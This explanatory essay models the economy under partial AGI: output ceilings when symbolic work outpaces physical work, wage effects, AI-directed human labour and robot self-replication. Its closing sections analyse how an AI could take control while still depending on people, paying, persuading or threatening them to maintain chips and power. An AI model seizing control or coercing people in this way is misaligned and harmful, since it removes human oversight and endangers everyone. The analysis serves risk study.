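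To measure the interval, a survey would have to ask the same people when they expect partial AGI and when they expect full AGI. Both questions would use the same standard of skill, reliability and cost, except that the second would add physical tasks. The survey should also ask directly for the number of years in between, and whether people expect the first partial AGI to learn new skills as fast as a human. Two people who give the same date for partial AGI might disagree about the wait because they are imagining machines that learn at different speeds.

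## What would change while AI matched humans only at symbolic work?

If machines could do all symbolic work but no physical work, the economy could grow only as far as people's physical work allowed. Output might still rise severalfold, and manual workers might earn much more for a while. AI could raise the limit by directing people's work and helping to design robots. Until robots could run power plants and chip factories, AI would still depend on people, but that dependence would be a weak safeguard against AI that people couldn't control.

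### Why output reaches a ceiling

Two kinds of work are poor substitutes if plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A restaurant with a brilliant menu and one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can make. This formula describes a whole economy of that kind:

output = 1 / (0.6/*C* + 0.4/*P*)

*C* is the amount of symbolic work and *P* the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If AI raises *C* to 10 while *P* stays at 1, output rises to 1 / (0.06 + 0.4), or 2.17. With unlimited symbolic work, the 0.06 falls to zero and output is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. The first tenfold increase in symbolic work therefore more than doubles output, and all further increases together add only 15 per cent more.

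Physical work then becomes much more valuable. Doubling *C* again, from 10 to 20, would raise output only from 2.17 to 2.33, while doubling *P* would raise it to 3.85. For a similar reason, Bara suggests that better tools and exoskeletons might be more useful than extra computing power.

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are illustrative, though not far from some estimates of the physical share of paid work. The ceiling comes from the form of the equation, and the table shows the results under other assumptions.

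| Symbolic work, *C* | Poor substitutes | Moderate substitutes, *C*^0.6 × *P*^0.4 | Perfect substitutes, 0.6*C* + 0.4*P* | Poor substitutes, but *P* doubles whenever *C* rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 3.98 | 6.4 | 3.85 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 15.8 | 60.4 | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 63.1 | 600.4 | 19.8 |

If symbolic and physical work are moderate or perfect substitutes, there is no ceiling. Perfect substitution is unrealistic for a whole economy, because accounting, for example, can't replace cooking. But symbolic work sometimes replaces physical work, as when a video call makes a journey unnecessary or a better diagnosis avoids an operation.

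In the last column, AI designs better tools, so each hour of physical work achieves more. Output still can't exceed 2.5 times *P*, but *P* now keeps rising.

The history of computing supports the idea of a bottleneck. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, points out that the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as when people did it by hand. Output did not rise a billionfold, because other kinds of work didn't keep up. Shulman expects computing power to add much more to output as computers take over more tasks. Partial AGI would cover far more work than arithmetic, so it could raise output much further, but the work it couldn't do would still limit the increase.

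### Would manual workers earn more?

Suppose the economy in the formula has 100 equally paid workers, 60 doing symbolic work and 40 doing physical work. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more of them would add to output. If AI raises *C* to 10 and nobody changes jobs, physical workers earn 4.7 times as much as before, while symbolic workers' pay falls by 95 per cent.

Most office workers would then want to switch to manual work. If all 60 did and were immediately as good at it as the original 40, *P* would rise to 2.5 and everyone would earn 3.3 times the old wage. The newcomers would reduce the original manual workers' pay rise but not cancel it.

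If people can move freely between office and manual work, they leave the offices just fast enough to keep pay equal in both. Pay stays at its old level until AI alone supplies 2.5 times the original amount of symbolic work. By then the last office worker has left, and any further increase in symbolic work raises pay. Manual workers might therefore see no benefit at first, and all the early gains would go to the owners of the AI.

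Real workers can't change jobs so easily. A 55-year-old accountant may never become a roofer, and a second electrician adds little to a firm with only one van. Displaced workers would probably move into jobs that need little training, such as cleaning and carrying, where pay could fall even as it rose for surgeons and electricians.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, considers two extremes, in which displaced workers either move freely to the remaining tasks or can't move at all. Growth is lower when they can't move, because nobody joins the people doing the scarce work. In the example here, free movement would raise the ceiling from 2.5 to 6.25.

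*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, in its model, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Workers' share of income falls even when wages don't, because output grows faster than pay. But existing estimates can't include a machine that matches people at every symbolic task, so they may not be a good guide to partial AGI.

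### Restrepo's model, with and without physical limits

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models growth and wages after AGI. He assumes that people and computers can each do every kind of work, that computers need a finite amount of computing power for each kind, and that the world's computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work by assuming that computers can control suitable machines, so his model describes the world after full AGI.

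Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. His possible examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, and his examples of supplementary work include crafts and hospitality. He then reasons as follows:

1. If only people did some piece of bottleneck work, their limited numbers would eventually hold back everything else. It would then pay to use computers for that work too, so machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work.
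2. Output then grows as fast as computing power.
3. Nobody will pay a worker more than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, so wages stop rising.
4. Output keeps growing while wages don't, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

People could still have jobs, particularly in supplementary work that isn't worth the computing power needed to automate it. Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If total wages fell below that level, a group of workers could leave, set up an economy without AGI and earn what people used to earn. This assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the argument could fail if the group had to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Some workers could also lose a great deal even if total wages didn't fall.

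Restrepo finds that if AI also automates research, output grows even faster than computing power. But this faster growth requires machines to do all the essential scientific work, including experiments that a partial AGI could plan but not carry out.

Partial AGI would be a stage on the way to Restrepo's economy. He expects a bumpy transition if progress depends mainly on new algorithms and computing power is plentiful. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn large premiums, but their pay drops suddenly once machines can do the last of those tasks. For example, an electrician might be very well paid until robots can wire a house.

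Bara changes one of Restrepo's assumptions, supposing instead that no amount of computing power can automate certain essential physical tasks. The model uses the formula for moderate substitutes, and workers always receive a fixed share of income, equal to the weight of physical work. Output growth is a weighted average of growth in computing power and growth in human physical work. If physical work has a weight of 0.4, computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, and the number and productivity of workers stay the same, then output and wages both grow by 12 per cent a year. In Restrepo's model, output would grow by 20 per cent a year and wages would level off.

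The choice of formula matters as much as the limit on automation. If symbolic and physical work are poor substitutes, growth eventually stops, but almost all income goes to physical workers because only their work is scarce. Even with *C* at 10, they would receive 87 per cent of income. Bara doesn't model office workers moving into physical jobs, but by the same reasoning as in the 100-worker example, their arrival would lower pay unless symbolic work grew faster than physical work.

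Machines could probably do every physical task eventually, since human bodies do them on about 100 watts. Bara also gives an example in which physical tasks are possible but require ten million times as much computing power as symbolic ones. Machines can then do the symbolic work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Those dates aren't forecasts. They assume that the world starts with 10²² operations a year, but Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10²¹ operations *per second*, or roughly 3 × 10²⁸ a year. Starting from that figure, machines could already do the symbolic work and would be able to do the physical work in about 17 years.

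### AI-directed human labour

Companies wouldn't have to wait for robots if people were willing to do physical work under an AI's instructions, with the AI supplying the knowledge and planning. Shulman expects workers to become more valuable for manual work than for thinking, according to a reader's summary, in *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI?*, of one of his interviews.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, describes how AI might guide human workers. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise each of them. It could also use the recordings to improve a whole factory, or coordinate many people on a complicated project by changing the plan as they worked.

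They estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, from three sources:

- **Better workers (about 2 times).** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run organisations (about 3 times).** The most productive firms achieve roughly this much more than the average firm.
- **More manual workers (about 2 times).** People who lose symbolic jobs move into physical ones.

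Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. In the formula for poor substitutes, raising *P* from 1 to 10 would lift the ceiling on output from 2.5 to 25, so AI might add more to the economy by directing physical work than by doing symbolic work.

The factor of three is the least certain. Productive firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice can't replace an old machine. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a less extreme comparison for firms than for workers, but the estimate is still rough. Instructions are also of limited use for work such as surgery, which depends on manual skill.

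The effect on pay is unclear. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise, though they are less sure of this if many more people do such work. They also expect wages to become more equal, because workers who follow the same instructions can more easily replace one another. An experienced mechanic could lose some of the extra pay earned for diagnosing engine problems, even if average pay for manual work rises.

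People might also hate working this way, because the AI would have to watch them constantly. Davidson and Hadshar admit that the gains could come with a loss of freedom.

### From directed workers to robot factories

AI-directed labour can't grow for ever, because there are only so many people and they can work only so fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to turn increasingly to robots, leading to what they call an industrial explosion.

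| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | About tenfold, once |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots that can make more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines that build things on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

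The first stage would help bring about the second. Workers directed by AI could convert car factories to make humanoid robots, according to the summary of Shulman's interview. The workers' cameras would also record thousands of trades in detail, and those recordings could become training data for the robots that replaced the workers.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. First, US manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If they invested all of that value in more buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

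Their second method is to estimate how soon a robot could earn the cost of another one. They assume that a humanoid costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, six times a manual worker's pay, because it works day and night and more productively. It would then earn enough to buy another in five months. Because new factories take time and money to build, they lengthen this estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace some of the people who now design and manage production.

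The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. The main text of Davidson and Hadshar's note gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but an appendix concludes with "a few years".

The number of robots would grow faster if robots became cheaper as companies made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. Twenty doublings would turn 10,000 robots into about 10 billion. That would take 20 years at a steady one doubling a year, but about six if the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings. If it started at three years and halved at the same rate, it would take about 18 years.

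AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives an even faster payback. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But if it worked eight hours a day at half a person's speed, it would take about eight months, even with no repair costs. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considers repairs a major obstacle. He says a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week wouldn't be economically viable, however cheap it was to make.

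Davidson and Hadshar base the growth rate in their third stage mainly on animals. They argue that complex machines might copy themselves as quickly as fruit flies, which can double in number in days, or rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These examples show that fast self-copying systems can exist in nature, but not that engineers could build one that also produces computer chips.

Most economists expect much less than this. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI could do most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, with robots able to help in any home or factory. Even then, economists forecast annual US growth of only 3.5 per cent. The scenario specified what AI could do but not how widely people would use it, and many respondents probably expected slow adoption. Economists may be relying too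 heavily on past technologies, but it would be strange for them to expect faster growth from a partial AGI that couldn't do the physical tasks.

### How long would AI need people?

A partial AGI would depend on human labour to keep running. People would have to repair its power lines, replace its broken chips and build its data centres.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the end of this dependence in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to hold them and keep the electricity on, among other things. Skill alone wouldn't be enough, because the robots would have to be in place already.

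Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. He points out that Waymo needed years to expand even after its cars worked, and that much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

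In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects AI to be able to do AI research without people well before it can produce its own chips and power. AI systems might therefore improve themselves very quickly while people still do the maintenance.

During this period, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because it would still need people's work. That would deter only a system that aimed to keep running and could recognize what it needed. People might still not be able to stop a dangerous AI by refusing to work for it.

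Dependence on human labor gives much less protection against an AI that takes control and leaves people alive. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly dominate the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. It could pay, persuade or threaten people to do them. Payment might be enough, since people often work for employers whose aims they don't share, and a power plant technician may not know who uses the electricity. The post about Shulman's interview asks readers what hourly pay and terms they would want for building an AGI's robots, and some people would no doubt do it for enough money.

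People could use their leverage only by refusing together, and many would suffer if they did. Shutting down the grid to stop an AI would also cut power to homes and hospitals. Refusing to make new chips would do less immediate harm, but existing chips would keep working for years.

How easily people could resist an AI depends a great deal on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. An AI that needed that many would depend on the cooperation of a large part of the economy, and people could resist it in many places. But she suggests that with enough robots, a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces might eventually do the remaining work.

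Lee agrees that people directed by AI could do the physical work a decade or more before robots could do it all, but he expects the work to require far more than a few thousand people. Even if robots did 99 per cent of it, somebody would have to be at a mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole to do the rest. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people the whole chain of AI production needs. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI would need to recruit or coerce only a tiny fraction of humanity.
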